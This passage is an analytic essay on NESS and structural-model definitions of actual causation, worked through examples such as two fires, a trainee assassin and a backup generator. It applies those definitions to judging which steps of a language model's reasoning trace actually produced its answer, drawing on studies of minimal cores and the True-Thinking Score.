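Wright and Puppe use Mill's account to decide which regularities are causal laws. For Mill, a law of nature must come from experience and hold without exception under any conditions that could actually arise. It must also belong to the smallest and simplest consistent set of regularities that explains everything else. Wright and Puppe argue that these requirements protect Mill's account from the counterexamples to simpler regularity theories. The requirements don't mention causes, and they exclude the rule linking Manchester to London in the hooters example. Mackie built his set of conditions so that this rule would have no exceptions, but it is not among the simplest regularities, because we can derive it from separate rules about clocks, hooters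 and working hours.

The flagpole case is harder to exclude. Wright does so by stipulating that causal laws run in one direction, with the "if" part causing the "then" part. This stipulation uses the word he is defining, so the charge of circularity holds on this point. His definition therefore can't explain causation in non-causal terms, but Fumerton and Kress themselves allow that it could still be valuable to someone who already understands causal sufficiency and wants to know which conditions contributed to a result.

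They have another objection, which a better account of laws doesn't remove. Suppose someone plants a bomb in a house, and its trigger is the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years. It goes off after five minutes. Nothing made the explosion certain, or even likely, so planting the bomb was not part of any sufficient set, although it caused the house's destruction. The but-for test correctly counts it as a cause. But if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb timed to go off ten minutes later, the but-for test would fail too, because the house would have been destroyed anyway. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so if a cause had to guarantee its result, what they write would rarely count as a cause.

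### Causes as equations

Halpern thinks that a usable definition of sufficiency needs a structural causal model. This is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others in the list. For the burned hunting lodge, let R be 1 if Rosaria's fire escapes and 0 if it doesn't, let V do the same for Vincenzo's, and let L be 1 if the lodge burns. If either fire is enough, the equation is

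L = max(R, V)

The equation has a direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Setting R and V fixes L, but burning the lodge some other way doesn't change R or V. Some variables, such as whatever made the campers careless, get their values from outside the model and form its background. To find out what would have happened, we use an intervention, which replaces one variable's equation with a value we choose, and then recalculate. Setting R to 0 leaves L at 1, because V is still 1.

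The equations also rule out a trick that Fumerton and Kress describe. Let N stand for the conditions that were sufficient for a fire in someone's basement. Since N is true, the statement "either the owner is not wearing a blue shirt, or N" is also true. This statement doesn't entail the fire by itself, but combined with the fact that the owner is wearing a blue shirt, it entails N and therefore the fire. The shirt is then a necessary element of a sufficient set. In a structural model, a set may contain only values of the listed variables, so it can't include an either-or statement of this kind.

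These models explain causation in terms that are already causal. Beckers writes that the equations stand for mechanisms already assumed to be causal, and argues that they play the same role as Wright's causal laws. (Wright told Beckers that he is sceptical of such formal accounts.) The circularity that worried Fumerton and Kress therefore remains, but the definition is still useful because, once the user supplies the separate dependencies, it determines which facts caused the result. In the lodge case, nobody disputes how the fire spread, and the only question is which facts count as causes.

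### Halpern's version of NESS

Halpern calls a set of facts S sufficient for a result if, against every possible background, setting the variables to the values in S produces the result. The set is strongly sufficient if it remains sufficient when we also fix any other variables at the values they actually had. A fact is a cause if it belongs to some set S such that:

- every fact in S actually held
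- S is strongly sufficient for the result
- S without that fact is not strongly sufficient.

Rosaria's fire passes, since {R = 1} is strongly sufficient and the empty set is not. Vincenzo's passes for the same reason.

The definition requires strong sufficiency in order to handle the poison case. Suppose the model has only three variables, for the poison, the shot and the death. Its equation has the same form as the one for the lodge, so the poison wrongly counts as a cause. Halpern therefore adds a variable that is 1 if the woman lives until the poison takes effect and then dies, and 0 otherwise. The shot makes it 0 here. Poison alone is still sufficient, but not strongly sufficient, because she survives if we hold the new variable at 0 and imagine that nobody shoots. The definition now gives the right answer, but only because someone found out that the poison never took effect and included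 that in the model.

Requiring sufficiency against every background is sometimes too strict. Suppose bad weather would have cancelled an election, but the weather is good and Mr. B wins. No set of votes guarantees his victory in all weather, so under this definition nothing caused it. Halpern concedes that this arguably reveals a problem, and suggests considering only some backgrounds.

### Beckers's links and chains

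Beckers keeps the actual background fixed and lets everything else vary. Under his definition, C = c directly NESS-causes E = e if C = c and some set W of actual facts together guarantee E = e, whatever values the remaining variables take, and W alone does not guarantee it.

The remaining variables include any that lie between cause and effect, so distant causes fail this test. In the Suzy and Billy example, suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Her throw doesn't guarantee that the bottle shatters under every setting of the other variables, since we could set both rocks to miss. But her rock hitting the bottle does guarantee that it shatters, and her throw guarantees the hit. Beckers therefore defines a NESS cause as the start of a chain of direct NESS causes. Billy's throw doesn't start such a chain, because his rock never hits the bottle.

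Chaining direct NESS causes together can also count too many things as causes. If Suzy doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit, so Billy's does, and the bottle shatters. Every link is a direct NESS cause, so her not throwing counts as a cause of the shattering, which Beckers calls unacceptable. His counterfactual NESS definition requires that C = c NESS-cause the result along some path p, and that there be another value of C that would not have NESS-caused the same result along p or along any path made up only of variables in p. Roughly, a cause must affect how the result comes about, even if the result would have come about anyway. An earlier, stricter definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens required that the alternative value would not have NESS-caused the result along any path at all, so it didn't count Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering.

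### Holding facts fixed and testing necessity

Halpern is better known for a different approach, which he developed with Judea Pearl. Under their 2005 definition, we can first change other variables, within limits, and then ask the but-for question of whether the result depends on the suspected cause. If we set Vincenzo's fire to 0, the lodge burns only if Rosaria's fire escapes, so hers is a cause.

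Halpern later replaced this with a simpler rule, which Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, sets out. We may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. A set of facts X is a cause of a result φ if, for some other variables W with actual values w, and some new values x′ for X,

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

which means that φ fails when we change X and hold W as it was. No smaller part of X may pass the same test.

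Beckers takes a preemption case from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A trainee assassin is on his first mission. If he loses his nerve, his supervisor will shoot the victim herself. The equations are

Victim dies = Trainee shoots or Supervisor shoots

Supervisor shoots = not (Trainee shoots)

In Hitchcock's story the trainee shoots. It's worth running the same equations for the day on which he freezes and the supervisor shoots. Together with the two fires, this gives the following causes:

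| Definition | Two fires | Trainee shoots | Trainee freezes, supervisor shoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither fire | nobody's action | supervisor's shot |
| Halpern's later rule (facts held fixed) | the two fires jointly | trainee's shot | supervisor's shot |
| Halpern's NESS | each fire | trainee's shot | nobody's action |
| Beckers's NESS | each fire | trainee's shot | supervisor's shot and trainee's freezing |
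| Beckers's counterfactual NESS | each fire | trainee's shot | supervisor's shot |

When the trainee shoots, only the but-for test gives the wrong answer. Under Halpern's later rule, we hold fixed the fact that the supervisor didn't shoot and remove the trainee's shot. The victim then lives, so the shot counts as a cause. It also counts as a cause under the NESS definitions, because it was enough for the death without the supervisor.

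The last column separates them, and Beckers uses it to argue that Halpern's version can't be a correct formalization of NESS. The supervisor fires the only shot and the victim would have lived without it, yet under Halpern's version her shot is not a cause. In this model the victim dies against every background, even when any of the facts that actually held are fixed. The empty set is therefore already strongly sufficient for his death, so no fact is a necessary part of a sufficient set. Under a definition that requires sufficiency across all backgrounds, an inevitable result has no causes, which is awkward for a test meant to handle backups.

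Beckers's plain NESS definition makes the opposite mistake, since it also counts the trainee's freezing as a cause of the death. The counterfactual version excludes the freezing because, if the trainee had shot, he would have killed the victim directly, and every variable involved would already be on the route through the supervisor. But if we add a variable for whether the trainee's bullet hits, shooting would have worked through a variable that the supervisor's route doesn't contain. The freezing then counts as a cause again, although nothing in the story has changed.

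### Where NESS and the Halpern-Pearl method part ways

Under the later rule, each of the two fires is only part of a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn treats every part as a contributor, and on that reading the rule gives the same result as NESS for the lodge. In other cases the two approaches give different answers about whether something contributed at all.

Beckers gives equations for one of them that fit this story. A lamp lights if the mains supply is on and a switch is closed, or if a generator is running. The generator runs when the mains is off. Suppose the mains is off, the generator lights the lamp, and the switch is closed. The 2005 definition counts the closed switch as a cause of the light, because it allows us to imagine the mains back on, and in that situation the lamp depends on the switch. Under NESS the switch is not a cause, because the running generator was sufficient by itself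 and the switch completed no other sufficient set. So the Halpern-Pearl method can wrongly count part of an idle backup as a cause, and asking which set was actually sufficient avoids this.

Neither approach handles unequal contributions well. In Dyrkolbotn's example, one dose of poison is lethal, and Bob receives half a dose from Jane and a whole dose from Julie. Dyrkolbotn says that Jane is not a cause under either the NESS test or Halpern's later rule, because Julie's dose was enough. Wright would count Jane as a cause, just as he counts the person who put the single drop in the tea. The formal definitions can give either answer, depending on how the causal model represents Julie's dose. Jane is a NESS cause if each half of that dose has its own variable, but not if the whole dose is one variable.

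The verdict on Jane also depends on what Julie could have done instead. If Julie might have given nothing, Jane is not a cause under either approach. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Jane is a cause, even though each woman's actions are the same in both cases. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for Jane's status to depend on Julie's options, and it's hard to think of one. Researchers have not settled on a single definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation (2021)* combines different formal notions of causal sufficiency with two readings of necessity to produce twelve definitions.

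### How far a cause was from being necessary

All these definitions answer yes or no. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a graded measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define a cause's degree of responsibility for a result as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the cause necessary for the result. A but-for cause needs no changes, so its degree is 1. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters have to change sides before any remaining vote is decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If she wins by 6 to 5, each vote for her has a degree of 1.

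For the two fires, k is 1 because removing one makes the other necessary, so each fire gets 1/2. The trainee's shot gets 1 because the supervisor didn't shoot, and holding that fact fixed doesn't count as a change. The measure therefore gives different scores to a cause that had an active duplicate and a cause whose backup never started, although a deletion test shows no effect in either case.

The degree doesn't measure how much a cause contributed. In the flooded cellar case, reducing the first neighbour's 1,000 litres to 999 is a single change that makes the other neighbour's one litre necessary. The one-litre neighbour therefore gets a degree of 1/2, the same as a camper whose fire could have burned down the lodge alone.

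## How can the NESS test be applied to the steps of a reasoning trace?

To apply the NESS test to a reasoning trace, we treat each step as a condition and the model's answer as the result. The model and the question stay in the background, like the oxygen in the hunting lodge case. A step t is then a cause of the answer if there is a set S of steps from the trace such that

- S contains t
- the model reaches the answer when it reads only the steps in S
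- the model doesn't reach the answer when it reads S without t.

Applying the NESS test to a reasoning trace means adapting a legal rule, and the result is not an established benchmark. Someone has to decide what counts as one step and how to remove it from the text, which lawyers never had to do. Both decisions affect which steps get credit for the answer.

### Choices the law doesn't settle

If the multiplication trace had put a1 and a2 in one sentence, that sentence would be sufficient by itself, whereas a1 alone is not. The size of a step also affects how much of a trace looks dispensable. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, searched for small sets of steps that preserve a model's answer. They could remove 33% of the units when they split traces into paragraphs, 46% when they used numbered steps and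 51% when they used sentences. A paragraph that contains one needed calculation has to be kept whole, including any text that isn't needed. Sentences are therefore the better unit for most traces, as long as each one still makes sense by itself.

Deleting a step is a cleaner test than corrupting it, because corruption leaves a competing result in the text, as "17 × 20 = 350" did. Nikankin and colleagues chose deletion for a related reason. Their tests remove many steps at once, and writing consistent replacements for all of them would require a capable model and introduce side effects. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes another option, which is to replace a step and have the model regenerate the steps that follow. This keeps the text coherent, but the model can also write the missing content back in.

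Deleting steps from a trace leaves gaps that may disrupt the model even if the remaining steps contain everything it needs. Nikankin and colleagues guard against this with a score called attainability, which measures how probable the remaining steps are under the model, given the question. The full trace scores 1, and answering with no steps scores 0. They accept only sets of steps that score at least 0.8.

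We then have to decide what counts as reaching "the answer". Chowdhury and Manocha distinguish two standards. A set of steps is answer-preserving if the model's most probable answer is the same as after the full trace. It is distribution-preserving if the probabilities of all the candidate answers stay within a tolerance ε of what they were. If a model gives 408 a probability of 99% after the full trace and 51% after part of it, that part is answer-preserving, but it isn't distribution-preserving if ε is small. In their data, the removable share fell from 46% under the answer-preserving standard to 39% under the distribution-preserving standard with ε at 0.10, and 34% with ε at 0.05. The answer-preserving standard fits the NESS question, which is about why the model gave this answer, not how confident it was.

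They also compare each result with the model's original answer, right or wrong, while Nikankin and colleagues compare it with the correct answer. The model's original answer is the right target for testing whether the model used its reasoning, since a model can faithfully follow its reasoning to a wrong answer.

Models usually sample their words at random, so the same steps may lead to the answer in one sample and not in another. Nikankin and colleagues allow for this by calling a set sufficient if at least four of five sampled answers are correct. This also handles the case of the bomb with the radioactive trigger, because a set of steps no longer has to guarantee the answer. But any cut-off makes some verdicts arbitrary. With a cut-off of 80%, a step that raises a set's success rate from 78% to 82% is a necessary element of the set, while one that raises it from 82% to 100% is not.

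### The multiplication again

The five-step trace for 17 × 24 has two a steps (340 and 68), two b steps (240 and 168) and the useless line c. The reader can add but not multiply. Five steps form 32 possible sets, counting the empty one, and the 14 that contain both a steps or both b steps are sufficient. Only {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} are minimal, meaning that removing any one step makes them insufficient.

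Step a1 passes the test because the set {a1, a2} gives 408 and a2 alone gives nothing, so a1 is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The same argument applies to a2 and, using the set {b1, b2}, to b1 and b2. Step c fails because any sufficient set that includes c also includes one of these pairs, so the set is still sufficient without c. Each of the four steps that pass has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since it becomes necessary once one step from the other route is deleted.

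| Method | Steps credited |
|---|---|
| Delete one step at a time | none |
| Delete all five together | all five, including c |
| Find one minimal sufficient set | a1 and a2, or else b1 and b2 |
| NESS test | a1, a2, b1 and b2 |

Deleting one step at a time applies the NESS test to only one set, the full trace. That set is sufficient, but no single step is necessary for its sufficiency, just as neither fire was necessary in the set containing both campers' fires.

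Translating the NESS test into tests on subsets of the text loses Wright's strict sense of "sufficient", which excluded the poison that never took effect. That sense would also exclude the b steps if the reader added 340 and 68 and stopped there. The subset tests can't exclude them, because their results are the same whether or not the b steps contributed.

### A shortcut through minimal sets

Checking every possible set of steps is infeasible for a long trace, but there is a shortcut if adding steps never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Sufficiency is then monotone, meaning that a set with the property keeps it whenever members are added. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) gives the example of having at least K members, which is monotone, unlike having an odd number of members.

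If sufficiency is monotone, the NESS steps are exactly the steps that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set.

*Every step in a minimal sufficient set is a NESS step.* Let M be a minimal sufficient set that contains the step t. Because M is minimal, removing t leaves a set that is not sufficient. So t is a necessary element of the sufficient set M.

*Every NESS step is in some minimal sufficient set.* Let t be a NESS step. Then some set S is sufficient, but S without t is not. We can remove steps from S one at a time until removing any other step would make it insufficient. Since S is finite, this ends with a minimal sufficient set M inside S. M must contain t, because otherwise M would be part of S without t, and by monotonicity S without t would be sufficient, which contradicts how we chose S.

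The first half doesn't need monotonicity, but the second half does.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same result for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. It calls a feature of the input relevant if the feature belongs to at least one minimal set that fixes the output. One of its examples has the same structure as the poisoned tea. A classifier outputs 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1, and it ignores a fourth feature. When all four are 1, the minimal sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The first three features are therefore relevant, although none is necessary, and the fourth is irrelevant.

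Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, prove a version for databases, where they want to find which rows caused a query to return a surprising result. To test a row, they adapt the Halpern-Pearl approach by deleting some of the other rows, then checking whether deleting that row changes the result. If deletion is the only change allowed, this is the same as the NESS test, because the rows left after the first deletions are the set S. The two approaches therefore can't disagree here as they do over lamps and generators.

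According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can change the output when altered. In the multiplication example, the minimal sets that can change the answer are the four pairs with one step from each route, and together they contain every step except c. A necessity test can therefore find every NESS step if it deletes the right groups of steps.

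Computing the full list of NESS steps can still take a long time. When sufficiency is monotone, the number of checks needed to find one minimal sufficient set grows only in proportion to the number of elements. But Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given feature belongs to any minimal sufficient set is NP-hard even for monotone classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case.

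### When a step misleads

Reasoning traces contain mistakes, and a mistake can undo what the other steps achieve. Drop the b steps and c from the multiplication, and add two lines after a1 and a2:

- m: correction, 17 × 4 = 78
- r: ignore that correction

The reader uses the latest figure unless the text withdraws it. From a1 and a2 it gets 408. With m added it gets 340 + 78 = 418, and with r added as well it gets 408 again. Adding m to a sufficient set therefore makes the set insufficient, so sufficiency isn't monotone here.

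The only minimal sufficient set is {a1, a2}, which doesn't contain r. But r is a NESS step, because the four lines together give 408 and the other three alone give 418. The union of the minimal sets is now too small, because it leaves out a line that the reader needed given the rest of the text.

Halpern's wording of the NESS test requires that no subset of S without the suspected cause be sufficient. If sufficiency is monotone, this is equivalent to the plain wording, that S is insufficient without the cause. In the example with m and r, Halpern's wording is stricter. {a1, a2} is a subset of the four lines that lacks r and is sufficient, so r is not a cause. His wording preserves the union result in every case, since any minimal set inside S would have to contain the cause, but it does so by not counting corrections such as r as causes. That seems a poor trade-off for reasoning traces, because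 models often correct themselves. It is better to keep the plain wording and accept that the minimal sets can miss some steps. In this example, single-step deletion identifies r, which the minimal sets miss, because deleting r from the full trace changes the answer.

Experiments suggest that failures of monotonicity are common. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, took traces from models that reason about images, cut them after every line and forced an answer each time. On 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice questions, the model gave the correct answer at some earlier point but ended with a wrong one. In these cases, the early steps were sufficient for the correct answer but the whole trace was not. Some of the early answers must have been lucky, since a long trace gives the model many chances to guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues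 point out that luck should help more on multiple-choice questions, where the rate was lower, so it probably doesn't explain most of the effect. When they classified 4,842 of these traces, most of the errors were faulty logic or misread images, and few were errors of calculation.

Planted mistakes have a similar effect. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) kept the first step of a trace almost intact but changed its result by 1 or 10, and the models' accuracy dropped substantially. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models recognize unhelpful thoughts when asked about them, but struggle to recover when the same thoughts appear in their own reasoning.

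The clearest numbers concern stored facts, not reasoning steps. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) gave models lists of short records in which later entries updated earlier ones, and asked for the current value. Gemma-2-9B was right 56% of the time when it could read the whole list, and at least 98% of the time when a selection program hid all but two of the records.

A stricter definition of sufficiency would restore monotonicity. Huang and colleagues count a set of features as sufficient only if fixing them determines the output whatever values the other features take, and Beckers's definition of a direct NESS cause has a similar requirement. Fixing more features can then never make a sufficient set insufficient. But a set of steps in a trace would be sufficient only if the answer stayed the same however the other steps were rewritten, even if one of them became "ignore everything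 above". Hardly any set of steps would pass, so deletion is more useful, even though it occasionally violates monotonicity.

### Searching for one minimal core

Researchers who look for sufficient sets in real traces usually settle for finding one. Chowdhury and Manocha define the minimal core of a trace as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's answer or, under the stricter standard, its answer probabilities. The compression ratio is the fraction of steps in the core, and the redundancy mass is the remaining fraction, which can be removed.

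Finding the smallest set for certain would mean checking all 2ᵀ subsets of a trace with T steps. They use greedy deletion instead:

1. Start with the full trace.
2. Try deleting each remaining step in turn, and note which deletions preserve the answer.
3. Of those, make the deletion that does the least harm, measured for example by how much less probable the answer becomes.
4. Repeat until every possible deletion changes the answer.

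This takes at most T(T + 1)/2 checks. A ten-step trace needs up to 55 checks, compared with 1,024 for an exhaustive search, and a 144-sentence trace needs up to 10,440. The result is irreducible, meaning that removing any single step would change the answer. It may not be the smallest sufficient set, because finding a smaller one may require removing several steps at once.

In the multiplication, the first deletions are all harmless, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the earliest step is deleted first, the procedure removes a1, then a2, which is useless without a1, then c, and stops at {b1, b2}. If the reader had actually added the a steps and stopped, the core would contain only steps it never used.

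Chowdhury and Manocha ran the procedure on six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to expert science questions, with three open-weight models and GPT-5. The traces were short, averaging 9.9 steps, partly because the researchers asked the models for numbered steps. The cores averaged 5.3 steps. Across all models and benchmarks, 46% of the steps were removable, and without them the answer stayed the same in 86% of cases. GPT-5's traces on the arithmetic problems had the largest share of removable steps, at 61%, and 96% of the answers stayed the same. On a set of competition problems, 34% of the steps in the smallest model's traces were removable, and 77% of its answers stayed the same.

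A long text might tolerate a good deal of deletion whatever one deletes, so they compared greedy deletion with two cheaper methods. One removes steps at random. The other measures the effect of deleting each step once, at the start, and removes the steps with the smallest effects first. On four of the benchmarks, the models kept their answers this often:

| Share of steps removed | Random | Ranked once | Greedy |
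|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 77% | 84% |
| 50% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Duplicates probably explain part of greedy deletion's advantage over the single ranking. A ranking made at the start gives a1 and b1 the same low score because each has a substitute. Greedy deletion retests the remaining steps after every removal, so it detects that b1 has become indispensable once a1 is gone.

The cores were also useful to other models. A model from a different family gave the original answer 85% of the time when it read a core, compared with 88% for full traces and 64% for random selections of the same length.

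### Why the answer survives only 86% of the time

Greedy deletion removes a step only if the answer stays the same without it, and Chowdhury and Manocha prove that the final set must be sufficient if the full trace was. By that reasoning, every core should preserve the answer, but only 86% do. Chowdhury and Manocha don't explain the discrepancy.

The most likely explanation is that sufficiency isn't a fixed fact about a set of steps, as the proof assumes. If the model's answers vary between runs, a set can pass the check during the search and fail when the researchers measure it again. The search makes this more likely because it keeps testing sets until one passes. Suppose five steps remain, and deleting any one of them leaves a text that yields the answer only half the time. If each deletion is checked once, the chance that at least one passes is 31/32, or 97%, and the search then accepts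 a set that will fail half the time. Nikankin and colleagues require four correct answers out of five, which lowers the chance of a false pass for each deletion from 50% to 19% but still leaves a 65% chance that at least one of the five passes.

A model may also fail to reach the same answer when it rereads the full trace, in which case the proof doesn't apply. Both explanations predict more failures on hard problems, where a model is less sure of its answer. The data fit this prediction, since the models kept 91% of their answers on easy questions and 69% on hard ones.

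A NESS test therefore needs more than one reading per set, because a single reading can, by chance, make an unnecessary step look necessary or the reverse.

### Duplicates that a core leaves out

A single core shows how few steps the model could have managed with. It doesn't show which steps were causes in the NESS sense, because it leaves out every duplicate. Chowdhury and Manocha give a trace that finds the sum of the squares of two positive numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The trace first uses the identity (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² to get 100 − 42 = 58. Then it finds the numbers, 3 and 7, and calculates 9 + 49 = 58. Each route is complete, but the core has only three of the six steps. Chowdhury and Manocha call such leftover steps redundant, which is accurate if the aim is to shorten the trace. They also say that a core is not a complete causal explanation.

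Nikankin and colleagues deliberately exclude duplicates. Before they look for a core, they cut the trace at the point where the model can first answer, so that they examine only one path. In the multiplication, this would remove b1, b2 and c before the search began.

Repeating the search in different orders would recover many of the duplicates. If sufficiency is monotone, every NESS step appears in the core for some order of deletion, because we can first delete everything outside its minimal sufficient set. Each core adds steps to the list, but a step that is still missing may appear under another order. The order also affected the size of the core in experiments by Nikankin and colleagues. When they deleted steps in random order, the cores averaged 22% to 33% of the part they examined, depending on the model and the benchmark. When another language model ranked the steps by importance,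 the cores averaged 31% to 43%.

When the right answer is known, looking for all the sufficient sets can find evidence that deleting one record at a time misses, as Allchin's experiments show. After he planted several copies of the record that answered the question, hiding any one copy no longer had an effect. The set of records that were each sufficient alone still included the copies, and separately trained models agreed more closely on that set as the number of copies grew. His method for finding evidence without labels first looks for records whose removal makes the answer clearly less probable. If it finds none, it keeps every record that is sufficient by itself. This works for duplicates and for chains of records that depend on one another, but he notes that it can't handle the two combined. The multiplication example combines them, so his method would return nothing, because deleting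 any single step has no effect and no step is sufficient by itself.

### When the model doesn't need the trace

The most serious limit on a NESS test for traces is that the model may be able to answer without a trace. In another example, Chowdhury and Manocha ask for 2x when x + 5 = 12 and report a core of two of the four steps. A model that can solve this without a trace needs neither step, so its minimal core is the empty set.

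If the empty set is sufficient and sufficiency is monotone, every set of steps is sufficient. No step is then necessary to any sufficient set, so none gets credit under the NESS test. If sufficiency isn't monotone, a correction like r can still get credit, but only for cancelling a mistake. Some definitions of monotonicity rule out a sufficient empty set. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020), which deals with a method for finding minimal sets, calls a property monotone only if the empty set lacks it, but with a language model the empty set may be sufficient.

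Partial ability also distorts the result. If the reader can work out 17 × 4 but not 17 × 20, a1 becomes sufficient by itself. The minimal sufficient sets are then {a1} and {b1, b2}, so a2 gets no credit even if the reader took the 68 from the page.

This affects a large share of ordinary test questions. Nikankin and colleagues excluded 15% to 25% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, depending on the model, because the model solved them too often without a trace. On a benchmark of science diagrams, all five models that Caldarella and colleagues tested scored within 1.2 percentage points of their usual accuracy when they had to answer immediately.

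Meliou and colleagues describe the same problem for databases. They divide rows into removable ones, which an investigator may delete, and permanent ones, which always stay. If the permanent rows already produce the result, no removable row is a cause. In one of their examples, a permanent row and a removable row can fill the same role in producing the result, so the removable row is not a cause. When they take the permanent row out of the example, the removable row becomes a cause.

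A model's hidden route to the answer is like the permanent row, so the remedy is to make it removable. The hidden route, h, becomes one more condition alongside the five steps. For a reader that has memorized 17 × 24, the minimal sufficient sets are then {a1, a2}, {b1, b2} and {h}. All four calculations pass the NESS test again, provided the investigator can switch h off without impairing the reader's ability to follow the text.

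Closing a model's hidden route to the answer is hard. In one experiment, Allchin blocks memory by changing the answers in a set of reading passages, so that the model's knowledge of the world doesn't help. Like the screening by Nikankin and colleagues, this finds questions with little or no hidden route, but it provides no evidence about questions that have one, where post-hoc rationalization is most likely. For those questions, the investigator has to disable the route inside the model or give the trace to a different model that lacks it. Even then, a NESS result shows that the steps were enough once the hidden route was closed, not whether the model relied on the steps or the hidden route when both were available.

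## Do scores that add a sufficiency test credit steps that necessity tests miss?

To run the full NESS test on one step, we would have to check every set of steps that contains it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use only two checks: whether the step matters when the steps before it are intact, and whether it matters when those steps are damaged. They call the average of the two results the True-Thinking Score. A 2026 revision extends the work to much larger models.

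### "And" steps and "or" steps

In a shorter post about the score, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe two ways a step can contribute. An "and" step works jointly with earlier steps, as when a model counts cases and each step adds a few. Damaging it changes the answer, so an ordinary necessity test detects it. An "or" step is an alternative to the earlier ones, such as a second solution or a check that reaches the same result. A necessity test misses it because the earlier steps still lead to the answer.

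The score has one half for each case. Let s be the step and y* the answer the model gives after its full trace. Zhao and colleagues cut the trace immediately after s, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability that the model gives to y*. They do this four times, with s intact or perturbed and with the earlier steps intact or perturbed:

necessity effect = P(y* | earlier steps intact, s intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, s perturbed)

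sufficiency effect = P(y* | earlier steps perturbed, s intact) − P(y* | earlier steps perturbed, s perturbed)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

Each sentence counts as a step. To perturb a step, they shift its numbers by a random amount of up to 3 in either direction, which leaves the wording and length almost unchanged. If the step has no numbers, they delete it. In the steps before it, they change only the numbers, so any verbal argument there stays intact, and the test is unlikely to detect that a later alternative to that argument would have been enough. For a set of common-sense questions, where numbers are rare, they had GPT-5 write subtly distorted versions of the steps instead.

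They take absolute values because a step can also push the model away from y*, and they want to measure how much the model used the step, regardless of the direction.

### Most steps score close to zero

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, mainly on mathematics problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and the American contests AMC and AIME. They call a step "decorative" if it has minimal effect on the answer, and they count the steps that score 0.005 or less. For these steps, the two effects together change the probability of y* by at most one percentage point.

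On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or lower, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, though not in strict order of size. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. High scores were rare. On AIME, the steps of a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.03, with 6.4% above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

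Zhao and colleagues checked whether the sufficiency half adds anything by sorting steps by whether their necessity and sufficiency effects were each above or below the mean for that effect. On several datasets, the two effects were very different for many steps. That supports measuring both, although the average score was 0.03, so an effect can be above the mean and still be tiny. Their steering experiments offer some further support, because a direction inside the model derived from both effects changed the model's use of a step more reliably than one derived from the necessity effect alone.

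The sufficiency half of the score is most informative about self-checks, the "aha moments" of the paper's title, where a model writes something like "Wait, let me verify". In one trace, a model works out the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches, then says it will compute this more accurately and gets 4.14 again. Perturbing the check doesn't change the answer, but this would happen whether the model ignored the check or had two good routes to the answer. The steps of the check also score below 0.005, which means they make almost no difference even when the earlier figures are wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that about 12% of one model's self-checking steps and 21% of another's scored this low. When they damaged the text before such checks, correct answers became wrong, even though the intact check could contain enough information to correct the error.

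This is good evidence that the model wasn't using the check as a backup, but weaker evidence that it couldn't have. The damaged figures were still in the text and conflicted with the check. The model might have followed the check if those figures had been removed instead.

### Running the score on the multiplication

Take the steps for 17 × 24 in order: a1 (340), a2 (68), b1 (240), b2 (168) and the useless line c. Assume that a perturbed step is worth no more to the reader than a missing one, and that the reader gives 408 with probability 1 when it can add a complete pair and 0 when it can't. Each entry below gives the probability with the step intact, minus the probability with the step perturbed:

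| Step | Earlier steps intact | Earlier steps perturbed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 − 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 − 0 | 0 − 0 | ½ |
| b1 | 1 − 1 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| b2 | 1 − 1 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 − 1 | 0 − 0 | 0 |

Only a2 gets any credit, whereas single-step deletion credits no steps. The credit comes from the necessity half of the score, because every sufficiency effect in the table is zero. Step a2 gets it because Zhao and colleagues cut the trace right after the step they are testing, before the b steps that could replace a2 have appeared.

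The same cut also leaves a1 without credit. After a1, the toy reader has 340 and nothing to add to it, so it can't give an answer, whether a1 is correct or not. A step that is only used later scores zero if the model can't yet predict anything about the answer. With real models, a good first step may raise the probability of the right answer a little. Still, this effect may help explain why Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average.

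The b steps are a complete second route to 408, the kind of alternative the sufficiency test was designed to find. The test misses them because we test b2 only after perturbing everything before it, including b1, which leaves the reader with only 168. When we test b1, the reader has only 240, since b2 hasn't been written yet. So b1 and b2 get the same score as c.

Now suppose the model had written the second route in one line:

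- d: 24 × 17 = 240 + 168

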